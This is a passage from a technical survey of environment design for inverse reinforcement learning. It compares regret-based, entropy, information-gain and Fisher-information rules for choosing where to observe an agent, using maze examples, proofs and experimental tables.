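The learner then updates all the values and repeats until they settle. One pass compares only $50 \times 15 = 750$ options, but the result is approximate. The scheme doesn't quite fit a maze with ordinary walls, because a wall between squares 2 and 3 blocks the mouse from both sides, so the two squares can't have separate settings. If the universe has no convenient structure, or only simulators are available, the learner trains policies in a sample of environments and compares their regrets directly.

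*ED-BIRL* combines this selection rule with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In each round it samples rewards from the posterior, finds the environment with the highest regret, and observes the agent there. This works for problems with a modest number of states.

For larger or continuous problems, *ED-AIRL* uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate the agent and a classifier to tell the two apart, then extracts a reward from the classifier. This produces a single estimate instead of a posterior, so ED-AIRL uses a set of estimates, one from each environment observed so far. It also computes a joint estimate from all of them. It then picks the environment where acting on the joint estimate would lose the most reward, averaged over the cases where each separate estimate is true.

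This substitute for a posterior is crude. If no environment so far has led the agent to pursue a particular goal, every estimate in the set may miss that goal, and then their agreement is no evidence of whether the goal exists. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that the training is unstable, so the estimates may differ for that reason alone.

### What the tests showed

In the maze test where ED-BIRL found all three goals, a learner that chose mazes at random and one that stayed in a single maze each found only the nearest goal. The random mazes had an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3. Some walled the agent in, and others left the same goal nearest. Even with eight mazes and a rule against walling the agent in, random choice didn't find all three goals. These results are illustrations from a few runs, without averages or error margins.

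Kleine Buening and colleagues measured the average loss on 500 new random environments, using the 50-state universe described above with four actions and one trajectory per round. Over ten rounds, ED-BIRL had a lower loss than learners that observed the agent in randomly chosen environments or in one fixed environment. It also did slightly better than the fixed-environment learner when both were tested in that fixed environment. These results are averages over only five randomly generated problems.

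The ED-AIRL experiments used a continuous maze and the physics simulator MuJoCo, where jointed figures learn to hop, run or swim. Adding walls or changing the figures' bodies and the strength of gravity produced 20 environments for observation and 10 others for testing. Every method received 50 trajectories. Methods that used several environments split these across ten in the maze and five in the other tasks, always starting with the standard environment. The table gives average scores in the test environments with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrating agent.

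| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 69 ± 1 |

(The paper also prints −6 for copying in Hopper. That figure appears to come from another method's result in HalfCheetah.)

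Using several environments helped more clearly than choosing them well did. In Hopper, both multi-environment methods beat the single environment by more than three standard errors. Choosing environments by regret beat choosing them at random by less than two standard errors in the maze and Swimmer, and scored slightly lower in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Ant, every learned reward did worse than random behaviour. Copying the agent's movements did much better than the other methods in Swimmer and Ant, where those movements evidently still worked after the changes.

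The learned rewards in the continuous maze suggest why one environment was not enough. The agent had to visit three targets in any order. In the standard environment, it always went right, then middle, then left. The reward learned from that environment alone favoured this order, so it penalised the learner for visiting the other targets when the right-hand one was blocked. ED-AIRL's reward encouraged visits in any order.

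Regret selection also avoided useless environments. One of the 20 mazes disabled the agent completely, so its behaviour there could reveal nothing, and ED-AIRL never chose that maze in five runs. A learner that picks nine of the 19 non-standard mazes at random has a 47 percent chance of including it. Regret selection would have a larger advantage if more of the environments were useless.

Regret selection takes a lot of computation because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds in MuJoCo took between half a day and a full day on one machine. Villin and colleagues compare regret selection with a rule based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy data determine an unknown quantity.

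### Looking for unpredictable behaviour

A cheaper idea is to pick the environment where the learner finds the agent's behaviour hardest to predict. Entropy can measure this for whole trajectories as well as for single choices. If trajectory $\tau$ has probability $p(\tau|E,\mathcal{D})$ under the learner's current beliefs, the entropy is

$$H(\tau\,|\,E,\mathcal{D}) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau|E,\mathcal{D})\,\log_2 p(\tau|E,\mathcal{D}).$$

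A choice between two equally likely paths has an entropy of 1 bit. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues present an algorithm that generates environments by maximising entropy. They report that it finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

If the agent always acts optimally on a dry floor and there are no ties, its behaviour is unpredictable only because the learner doesn't know the reward. The maze where its behaviour is hardest to predict is then also the most informative. This doesn't hold for a noisy agent, because some of its behaviour would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the reward.

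*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how choosing starting points by the entropy of the agent's actions can fail. In its 6 by 6 grid, the learner chooses where the agent starts and has to infer the rewards for mud, water and lava. One corner is a jail, which the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so the agent picks among them at random, which gives 2.3 bits of entropy per step. An earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues, which adds up this entropy along a path, put the agent in jail every time, so the learner learned nothing about the three rewards.

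### Expected information gain

The remedy is to subtract the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the reward. What is left is the *expected information gain*:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(E) = H(\tau\,|\,E,\mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[H(\tau\,|\,R,E)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau|R,E}\bigl[\log_2 p(\tau|R,E) - \log_2 p(\tau|E,\mathcal{D})\bigr].$$

The gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward. In the jail the two terms are equal, so it is 0.

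In the earlier two-arm example, the learner thinks that $y$ is either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. The noisy mouse goes to $y$ with probability 0.25 if $y$ is 0.3 and 0.71 if $y$ is 0.5. Its choice has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, but an average of 0.84 bits would remain if the learner knew $y$. The information gain is therefore only 0.16 bits, whereas an optimal mouse would have revealed the full bit.

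To estimate the gain, Bajgar and colleagues sample 20 rewards from the posterior and simulate two trajectories for each. They compare how probable each trajectory is under its own reward with how probable it is on average under all 20. Slips on a wet floor don't distort the comparison, because the chance of a slip is the same under every reward and cancels out. The estimate takes a lot of simulation, so they also tried running more of the simulations from promising starting squares. This matched the simpler method with about half as many simulated trajectories.

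In both grid tests, choosing by information gain left less uncertainty about the rewards than choosing at random or by either of two entropy rules, and led to better policies. The learner learned more from a whole trajectory than from a single action in one state. It learned even more when it could pick as many separate states as the trajectory had steps, because it could choose each one for how informative it was. A human driver, however, may find it easier to drive for a minute than to comment on dozens of unrelated snapshots.

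The formula covers any choice of environment, but these experiments varied only the starting square. They show that choosing the starting square by information gain can avoid wasted demonstrations when the dynamics are fixed, but they don't show how well this would work for choosing the dynamics.

### When regret and information disagree

Suppose the learner can run one of three mazes with an optimal mouse that breaks ties at random. In each, the mouse chooses between squares one step away and stays in the one it reaches, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The learner knows these facts about the squares:

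- In maze A, one square is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0.45 or 0.55, with equal probability.
- In maze B, one square is worth 0.2 and the other is worth 0 with probability 0.9 or 1 with probability 0.1.
- In maze C, three squares are all worth the same known amount.

| | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least share of probability removed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
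| Expected information gain (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0 |

The entropy rule picks maze C, where the learner finds out nothing. The volume rule, with volume measured by probability, and the information gain rule both pick A, because it settles a question whose possible answers are equally likely. The regret rule picks B, where the mouse will probably do what the learner expects, but the learner would lose a great deal if it were wrong.

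The experiment in A leaves the learner with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the experiment in B leaves it with 1 bit. A psychologist who wants to describe the mouse's preferences should therefore choose A. But a machine that will later have to choose for the mouse, with either maze equally likely, should learn from B, because its average loss would be 0.06 instead of 0.2.

Regret depends more heavily than volume does on the probabilities the learner assigns to unlikely possibilities. If the learner lowered the probability of the valuable square in B from 10 percent to below 3 percent, the regret rule would switch to maze A. The regret rule also takes the maximum over every environment in the universe. If the machine will never act in a maze like B, the high regret there is irrelevant, and the learner should restrict the maximum to the environments where it expects to use the reward.

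### Asking whether the policy is good enough

Information gain can also serve the machine's purpose if the learner seeks information about whether its policy is right rather than about what the reward is. *PAC-EIG*, from the later of the two papers by Bajgar and colleagues, does this. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, which here means that, according to the posterior, the policy loses less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

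In each state, each alternative action falls into one of three classes relative to the learner's own choice: no better, better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or better by at least that much. PAC-EIG picks the query expected to reveal the most about which class each alternative belongs to. Once the learner has established that an action is best, it doesn't need to determine whether that action beats the next one by 4 or by 6.

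The guarantee covers queries about single states in one fixed environment. If no policy is reliable enough yet, then in at least one state the learner's action has a probability of at least $\delta/d$ of being too costly, where $d$ is the number of states. A Boltzmann-rational agent behaves differently in that state depending on whether the learner's action is right, so one observation there yields at least a certain amount of information. The learner started with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it must eventually succeed. With $q$ actions, the expected number of queries is at most

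$$\frac{4h\,q^2(q-1)^3\,d}{\delta\,\bigl(1-e^{-c(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\bigr)^2}, \qquad h \le d\,q\,(q-1)\ln 3.$$

This bound is useless for predicting how many queries are needed in practice. For 100 squares, five actions, $\gamma = 0.8$, $c = 4$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about 2.4 trillion queries. In a 10 by 10 grid with the same $c$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a variant of PAC-EIG reached the target within 50 queries. The variant gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often. Without these weights, PAC-EIG did about as well as choosing queries by how much information they give about the reward.

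That grid had only two possible starting squares, so much of it was irrelevant to good behaviour. The weighted rule led to policies with lower regret than the rule that maximised information about the reward. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well, because knowing the reward in any part of the grid was useful.

### Choosing an environment and a question together

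Some people can judge a robot's behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, therefore adapt environment design to comparisons. The learner chooses an environment and two trajectories in it, and a person says which trajectory they prefer. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a route's length and how much of it crosses grass, and the learner has to infer the weights $w$. It looks for

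$$\max_{E}\;\max_{\tau_A,\tau_B}\;\bigl(H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I[H(w\,|\,I)]\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the person's answer. The bracket is again the expected information gain. A comparison with two possible answers can yield at most 1 bit, so a poorly chosen pair wastes much of what the person could have told the learner.

For a given environment, CRED samples weights from its current beliefs, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then looks for the pair whose comparison would reveal the most about the weights. For a delivery robot, the pair might be a shortcut across grass and a longer paved route. An outer search changes the environment, for instance by turning a stretch of grass into asphalt, and repeats the process to find a better pair. The person compares the trajectories on a screen, so nobody has to alter a real environment.

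Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. They measured accuracy by the correlation between true and inferred rewards, which doesn't depend on the units of reward. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. It passed 0.95 within four questions in the landing task and ten in the table task. A method whose questions were about variations on its current best guess in a fixed environment levelled off at around 0.6.

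Both parts of the method contributed. Accuracy was lower or rose more slowly when Tung and colleagues either fixed the environment or kept environment design but generated trajectories from the best guess alone. Choosing environments at random was generally worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did at least as well as CRED. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they could cover more combinations of terrain.

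That freedom was less helpful with real people. In a study with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task for each method, the median correlations were as follows:

| Method | Coffee on a table | Food delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the best guess, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All these differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories in the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for random trajectories and 5 for the best-guess method.

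The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from designing the environments, because no group of participants compared CRED's kind of trajectory pairs in fixed or random environments. Tung and colleagues also assigned the participants' preferences, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This let them check the inferred weights, but it left out people who are unsure what they want or whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

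## How many demonstrations are needed when the agent's behaviour is noisy?

Villin and colleagues give what they believe is the first bound on the number of demonstrations a learner needs when the agent is noisy and the learner chooses among several environments. Amin and Singh's guarantee for the greedy rule assumes an agent that never makes mistakes, and the bound for PAC-EIG covers questions about a single environment.

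Their agent is entropy-regularised and acts for $H$ steps without discounting. They describe its reliability by $\eta = 1/\lambda$, the inverse of the temperature, which the learner knows. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the learner has to estimate the weights $\theta$. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks an environment $P$ from its universe $\mathcal{P}$ and watches $m$ trajectories there. The *transfer error* is the value that a machine loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, in whichever environment of the universe this loss is largest. (Value here includes the bonus for randomness.)

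### One environment as a baseline

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the same kind of agent in one fixed environment. The learner looks for weights under which the agent would, on average, meet each feature as often as it did in the demonstrations. Suppose a mouse with $\eta = 1$ chooses once per trial between squares x and z, and the learner is told that z is worth 0. If the mouse goes to x in 73 of 100 trials, the learner estimates that x is worth $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$.

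A small error in the estimate causes only a small loss. If x is really worth 1 and the learner estimates 1.1, a machine that acts on this estimate loses 0.00095 per trial. With an estimate of 1.2, it loses 0.0037, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Errors in the weights typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards with $d$ features in a deterministic environment, the loss is at most of order $d/(\eta n)$, up to logarithmic factors, once $n$ is large enough. Earlier results guaranteed only a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, at which cutting the loss tenfold takes 100 times as much data instead of ten times. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can make the squared error in the reward weights shrink faster than $d/(\eta n)$, if each direction of error counts according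 to how strongly it affects behaviour.

Random transitions make the problem harder because, on a slippery floor, slips change how often the mouse meets each feature without revealing what it wants. A larger number, the *effective dimension* $d_\star$, then replaces $d/\eta$ in the bound. A learner could avoid this extra noise by maximising the likelihood of the mouse's choices alone, but this problem is generally non-convex and may have no fast solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both as accurate as possible and fast to compute on such floors.

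These bounds don't count errors that have no effect on behaviour in the one environment where the learner watched the agent. Such errors can lead to poor behaviour in other environments, so Villin and colleagues extend the analysis to environments that the learner chooses as it learns.

### Curvature as information

The mouse's best attainable value, as a function of the reward for x, is $V(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$. The slope of this curve is the probability $p$ that the mouse goes to x, which is 0.73 at $x = 1$. The curvature is the rate at which $p$ changes with the reward, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.197 at $x = 1$. At $x = 5$ the curvature is only 0.0066, because the mouse goes to x more than 99 percent of the time and would do so for any similar reward. The learner therefore needs about 30 times as many trials to estimate x as well as it would at $x = 1$.

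With several unknown weights, the curvature is the matrix of second derivatives

$$F_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta).$$

The matrix $F_P(\theta)$, which Villin and colleagues call the information that $P$ provides, is proportional to the Fisher information. For any direction $v$ in which the weights could change, $v^\top F_P(\theta)\,v$ measures how strongly the agent's behaviour in $P$ responds to that change. In a deterministic environment, $F_P(\theta)$ is $\eta$ times the covariance of the agent's feature counts, so trajectories that vary a lot between demonstrations are informative.

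The curvature is 0 in directions that demonstrations in $P$ can't reveal, such as potential shaping and changes to rewards in states the agent can't reach. The remaining directions form the *identifiable subspace* $U_P$, which depends on the environment but not on the agent's reward. The subspaces of all environments in the universe span a joint subspace $U$ of dimension $d_U$.

The learner needs to know these subspaces before it can estimate anything safely. In the earlier cage example, the lamp goes on and off by itself. If it is on for longer than expected during the demonstrations, a learner that matches feature counts will try to attribute the extra light to the agent's preference for it. No such preference could change how often the lamp is on, so the estimated reward grows to the largest value allowed. Villin and colleagues prevent this by using only the part of each observation that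 lies in $U_P$.

### From a polytope to an ellipsoid

Since a noisy agent's choices never rule out a reward completely, the learner can only describe a region that probably contains the true weights. Let $\theta_k$ be its estimate after $k$ rounds, and let $F_k$ be the sum of the information matrices of the environments it has used, taken at the true weights $\theta$. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the true weights satisfy

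$$(\theta_k-\theta)^\top F_k\,(\theta_k-\theta) \;\le\; \beta_k^2 = \frac{16\,d_\star}{(1-e^{-1})^2\,m}\,\ln\frac{3\eta d_\star k m}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every later round at once. Here $d_\star$ is at least $d_U/\eta$, and equal to it in deterministic environments.

This inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the learner has collected more information. $F_k$ grows steadily with more rounds, while $\beta_k^2$ grows only logarithmically, so the ellipsoid shrinks.

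### Comparing new information with old

The learner should look for an environment that provides information where the ellipsoid is wide. Villin and colleagues measure this by the *gain*

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v\in U}\frac{v^\top F_P(\theta)\,v}{v^\top F_k\,v}.$$

The numerator is the information about direction $v$ that one more round in $P$ would add, and the denominator is the information the learner already has about $v$. A machine planning with $\theta_k$ in environment $P$ provably loses at most $g_k(P)\,\beta_k^2$. Since $\beta_k^2$ is the same for every environment, the environment with the largest gain also has the worst guarantee.

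For a two-dimensional example, let x be worth 1 and y be worth 0.5, both unknown to the learner, and let z still be worth 0. Each trial is a single choice. In maze A the mouse chooses between x and z, in maze B between y and z, and in maze C between x and y. The learner has run 100 trials in A and 10 in B. With x and y as the axes, its information is

$$F_k = \begin{pmatrix} 19.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.35\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{and maze C offers}\qquad F_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.235 & -0.235 \\ -0.235 & 0.235\end{pmatrix}.$$

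The ellipse extends $0.23\,\beta_k$ from its centre along the x axis and $0.65\,\beta_k$ along the y axis.

| Maze | Choice | Gain now | Gain after one trial in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x or z | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | y or z | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| C | x or y | 0.112 | 0.101 |

Another trial in A would add only 1 percent to what the learner knows about x. Maze C has the largest gain, because the learner knows x fairly well and can measure y against it, while also learning a little more about x. A trial in C shrinks the area of the ellipse by 5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for A. It also lowers the gain of B, since B and C both provide information about y.

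By the usual large-sample approximation, half the gain in this example is the average value a machine would lose in that maze, so the gain rule resembles regret-based design but takes much less computation. To choose the 50th of 100 mazes, the regret rule solves on the order of 5,000 planning problems. The gain rule reuses policies the learner has already computed while estimating the reward.

### Why the proof needs a warm-up

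The true gain depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it has to use its current estimate. A bad estimate can make the calculated curvature very wrong. For example, a learner that believed x was worth 5 instead of 1 would estimate the information in maze A at a thirtieth of its true value.

Villin and colleagues therefore divide the procedure into two phases. In the *warm-up*, the learner cycles through all environments, which requires no estimate. In the *active phase*, it always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

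In the proof, the curvatures at two sets of weights a distance $r$ apart differ by at most a factor of $e^{Rr}$, where $R = \eta B_\phi H(H+1)$ and $B_\phi$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. The warm-up ends when the information in every direction of $U$ reaches $2R^2\beta_n^2$. The relevant error in the weights is then at most $1/R$, so the estimated curvatures are within a factor of $e$ of the true ones. The proof of the ellipsoid also depends on this condition, because it treats the curvature as nearly constant around the true weights.

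### The transfer theorem

Suppose that the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and that $m \le \eta d_\star H^2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in every environment of the universe is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U\,\ln(nm)\,\ln(\eta d_\star nm/\delta)}{nm}.$$

The product $nm$ is the total number of demonstrations, so doubling it halves the bound, apart from the logarithms. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but doesn't appear in the bound.

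The main idea of the proof is that large gains can't last. Each trial in maze C multiplies the determinant of $F_k$ by one plus the gain, which is 1.112 at first. But each round can add only a limited amount of information, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about $d_U\ln k$ over $k$ rounds. The average gain during the active phase is therefore at most about $d_U\ln k$ divided by the number of active rounds. An environment's gain never rises, and the learner always picks an environment whose gain is close to the largest, so by the end no environment can have a gain much above this average. Multiplying by $\beta_n^2$, which is of order $d_\star/m$, gives the theorem.

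A learner that kept cycling through all the environments would get a bound of order $d_\star|\mathcal{P}|/(nm)$, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of environments. If only one environment is informative, it uses most of its demonstrations on the others. With five features and 100 environments, active selection makes the bound about 20 times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. When there are fewer environments than unknown directions, cycling gives the smaller bound.

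In deterministic environments, the limit on $m$ is $d_U H^2$ demonstrations per round, which is 50,000 for five features and 100 steps. A laboratory where rebuilding the maze is slow can therefore collect large batches without weakening the guarantee, provided it still runs enough rounds.

### Environments outside the universe

For an environment $P$ that the learner could not have chosen, the theorem adds a term of order

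$$g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2.$$

Here $g_\perp(P)$ is the largest curvature of $P$ in directions outside $U$, and $B_\theta$ is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector. The term doesn't contain $n$ or $m$, so more demonstrations from the same universe can't reduce it.

If the learner in the example can use only maze C, it will eventually learn that x is worth 0.5 more than y, but not how either compares with z. An algorithm that starts from 0 and moves only in the identifiable direction, as the paper's does, will settle on 0.25 for x and −0.25 for y. A machine with these rewards behaves perfectly in C. In maze A, it chooses x with a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.73 and loses 0.066 per trial. More trials in C would not reduce this loss, and only adding A or B to the universe would help.

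### Tests on random environments

Villin and colleagues compared learned rewards with copying as part of a larger test of the gain rule. Each universe held ten deterministic environments with 20 states, and the learner saw one demonstration per round for 100 rounds, with $H = 100$ and $\eta = 20$. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds. They set the warm-up to a third of the budget and also tried using the gain rule from the start. They tried to make all pairs of environments differ equally in "uniformly diverse" sets, while some pairs differed more than others in "arbitrarily diverse" sets. The table shows the worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

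| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then gain rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret-based design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling through all ten environments was barely better than copying the agent's policy from one. The gain rule cut the loss by a third with the same number of demonstrations. It mostly chose environments similar to many others and the most isolated one. In the uniformly diverse sets, it chose all ten about equally often, so it could do little better than cycling.

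The uniformly diverse sets may also have been less diverse than intended. Villin and colleagues aimed for a second principal angle of 45 degrees between environments but report an average of 0.03 radians, or less than 2 degrees. Unless that is a misprint, the environments in these sets still shared some ambiguities almost completely, and no selection rule could have done much to resolve them.

These tests used a variant of the rule in the theory. The gain defined above depends only on the direction where the new information is largest compared with the old. The variant uses the logarithm of the factor by which the determinant of $F_k$ would grow, which depends on every direction. The theorem covers both rules. Without a warm-up, the original rule scored 15.23 in the arbitrarily diverse sets, so the choice of rule mattered more than whether there was a warm-up.

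Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all environments before the first demonstration, by computing the information as if every reward were 0. The best version scored 12.64, almost the same as the adaptive rule. But in mazes, a list fixed in advance did worse than cycling. A likely reason is that an agent with no rewards wanders all over the maze, while a mouse with a goal visits only a few squares, so the information computed beforehand is misleading.

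### Tests on mazes

The maze tests used 7-by-7 grids in which the agent received a reward for waiting on any of three goal squares. The universe contained 100 mazes, from almost empty ones to ones with walls around every goal. With 20 demonstrations, the gain rule without a warm-up reached the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Its warm-up lasted only about 33 rounds, so the agent had not yet been observed in most of the mazes when the active phase began.

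The gain rule also did better than cycling and regret-based design in universes of 5 and 20 mazes. Villin and Dimitrakakis co-wrote the paper on regret-based design too, so they had good reason to implement it properly, but nobody else has published a comparison of the two rules.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because it gives the gain rule an advantage over cycling only when the universe contains more environments than there are identifiable directions. An almost empty maze of 49 squares with five actions has at least 196 such directions, but the universe contained only 100 mazes. The test with random environments had 100 unknown rewards and only ten environments. In practice, the gain rule seems to benefit from skipping redundant environments even when the universe is much smaller than the theorem requires.

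### The gap between theory and practice

The proof requires a warm-up far longer than any of the experiments. With the settings of these tests, $R$ is 202,000, and one demonstration provides at most 200,000 units of information in any direction. Even if only one direction were unknown, the condition for 90 percent confidence would require more than $3\times10^{12}$ units, or at least 16 million rounds, and the tests ran for 100. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these tests, and the evidence that the rule works with small budgets is entirely experimental.

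The learner can't compute the required length exactly, because it depends on the true weights. Villin and colleagues derive an upper limit that the learner can compute, but it contains the factor $e^{RB_\theta}$, which has more than 87,000 digits with the settings above.

The warm-up made results worse in the experiments. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the loss in the training environments rose steadily with the share of the budget that went to cycling. Using one third of the budget for cycling raised the loss by about 15 percent, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the gain rule may not need a warm-up because it starts with directions that the learner hasn't covered yet. For example, if the learner had never used maze B or C, it would have no information about y, and the gains from those mazes would be very large under any estimate of the rewards.

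Errors in the estimate can also partly cancel, since they affect both the new information and the old. Suppose the learner has run five trials in A and ten in B, and the mouse went to x all five times, so the learner estimates x at 5. It then computes gains of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.33 for A, B and C, while the true gains are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.34. Its estimates of the curvature are badly wrong, but it still picks the right maze, C. A proof that used this might need a much shorter warm-up, though nobody has shown that such cancellation is common.

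### What the method requires

All of these tests used environments small enough to list every state, and a simulated agent that followed the assumed formula exactly. The learner needs the features, the temperature (a wrong value biases the result) and the dynamics of every environment in the universe. It must also solve a planning problem for each environment whenever it updates its estimate, which becomes slow in large universes.

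The theory doesn't extend to an agent that always takes the best action, because such an agent corresponds to an infinite $\eta$, and $R$ grows with $\eta$. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose training a neural network to represent the reward and using its last hidden layer as the features, but they haven't tested this.

### Why unsolvable mazes can help

Kleine Buening and colleagues see it as an advantage that regret-based design generally picks environments the agent can solve. If the agent's actions make no difference in an environment, all policies do equally well there, so the regret is close to 0 and the learner chooses a different environment.

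About a third of the mazes in the later tests were unsolvable, and the gain rule often picked them. In many of these, the mouse couldn't reach any goal but could still walk around most of the grid. An entropy-regularised mouse with no goal in reach chooses all its actions equally often, so the learner can conclude that the squares within reach are all worth the same. This is strong evidence, because with $\eta = 20$ even a reward of 0.1 for waiting on a square would make the mouse about seven times as likely to wait there on its last step as to make any particular move.

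A solvable maze can be much less informative. A mouse that reaches a goal in ten of its 100 steps spends the other 90 waiting there. If the goal is clearly better than everything else, those 90 steps reveal almost nothing about the other squares.

The two arguments are compatible if "unsolvable" and "degenerate" mean different things. In a maze where every action has the same effect, such as the jail where the entropy rule failed, neither regret nor gain gives the learner a reason to watch a mouse whose reward depends only on its position. In an open maze with blocked goals, the mouse's choices matter and regret is above 0, as long as the learner thinks one of the reachable squares might be valuable. So the useful criterion is whether the learner is unsure what the mouse would do if it had a free choice, and a maze can meet it without a reachable goal.

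However, an unsolvable maze is informative only if indifference makes the agent wander. A mouse that never errs may break ties between equally good actions in any way, and a real mouse with nothing to gain may sit still. A learner that expects an indifferent mouse to wander would then wrongly infer that this one strongly prefers the square it is sitting on.

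## What if the learner is wrong about how the agent decides?

The learner that misreads a motionless mouse has assumed the wrong *decision rule*, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The learner needs such a rule to compute any consistent set, posterior or ellipsoid. So far we have assumed that it knows the rule exactly, including the discount factor or the temperature.

### An unknown discount factor

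In the two-arm maze, where x is $k$ steps further away than y, the mouse goes to y exactly when $y \ge \gamma^k x$. Suppose the learner lengthens the arm to x one step at a time, and the mouse first prefers y at $k = 11$. The ratio $y/x$ then lies between $\gamma^{11}$ and $\gamma^{10}$. If $\gamma = 0.8$, the mouse values y at about a tenth of x (between 0.086 and 0.107), but if $\gamma = 0.9$, it values y at about a third of x (between 0.314 and 0.349).

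No choice of $k$ distinguishes the two cases. A mouse with $\gamma = 0.8$ and a ratio of 0.1 becomes indifferent at $k = \ln 0.1/\ln 0.8 = 10.3$. A mouse with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a ratio of 0.337 becomes indifferent at the same $k$, so the two mice make the same choice in every two-arm maze.

A gamble does separate them. One arm ends at y, and an equally long arm ends at a device that sends the mouse to x with probability $p$ and otherwise to a square worth 0. This is a small version of the gamble a learner with full control would build. The delay is the same in both arms, so the discount factor cancels, and the mouse takes y exactly when $y \ge px$.

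| Experiment | $\gamma = 0.8$, ratio 0.1 | $\gamma = 0.9$, ratio 0.337 |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, $k = 10$ | x | x |
| Two arms, $k = 11$ | y | y |
| y or a 20 percent chance of x | gamble | y |

Once the learner has used gambles to find that the ratio is 0.1, it can infer from the switch between $k = 10$ and $k = 11$ that the discount factor is between 0.794 and 0.811.

A learner that never offers the mouse a gamble may not detect its mistake. Suppose the mouse's discount factor is 0.8 and y is worth 0.1 to it, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and infers that y is worth 0.337. The learner still sends the mouse the right way in every two-arm maze, because its two errors cancel. Correcting only the discount factor would make its choices worse, because it would give up on x at $k = 5$ instead of $k = 11$. Given a choice between y and a 30 percent chance of x, the learner would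 take y, which is worth a third as much to the mouse as the gamble.

The universe must therefore contain environments that separate the reward from the decision rule, as well as one reward from another. The volume rule can find them if the learner treats the discount factor as another unknown, and the greedy rule's guarantee still holds. Suppose $\gamma$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, and all pairs of rewards in the unit square are equally likely. After the switch at $k = 11$, $\gamma = 0.8$ has 38 percent of the remaining probability and $\gamma = 0.9$ has 62 percent. Another two-arm maze would remove none of it, while the gamble with $p = 0.2$ is sure to remove at least 38 percent.

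To learn from the gamble, the learner must also assume that the mouse weighs outcomes by their actual probabilities. A mouse with a ratio of 0.337 that treats a 20 percent chance as 40 percent would gamble, and the learner would conclude that its ratio was below 0.2.

### What a wrong assumption looks like

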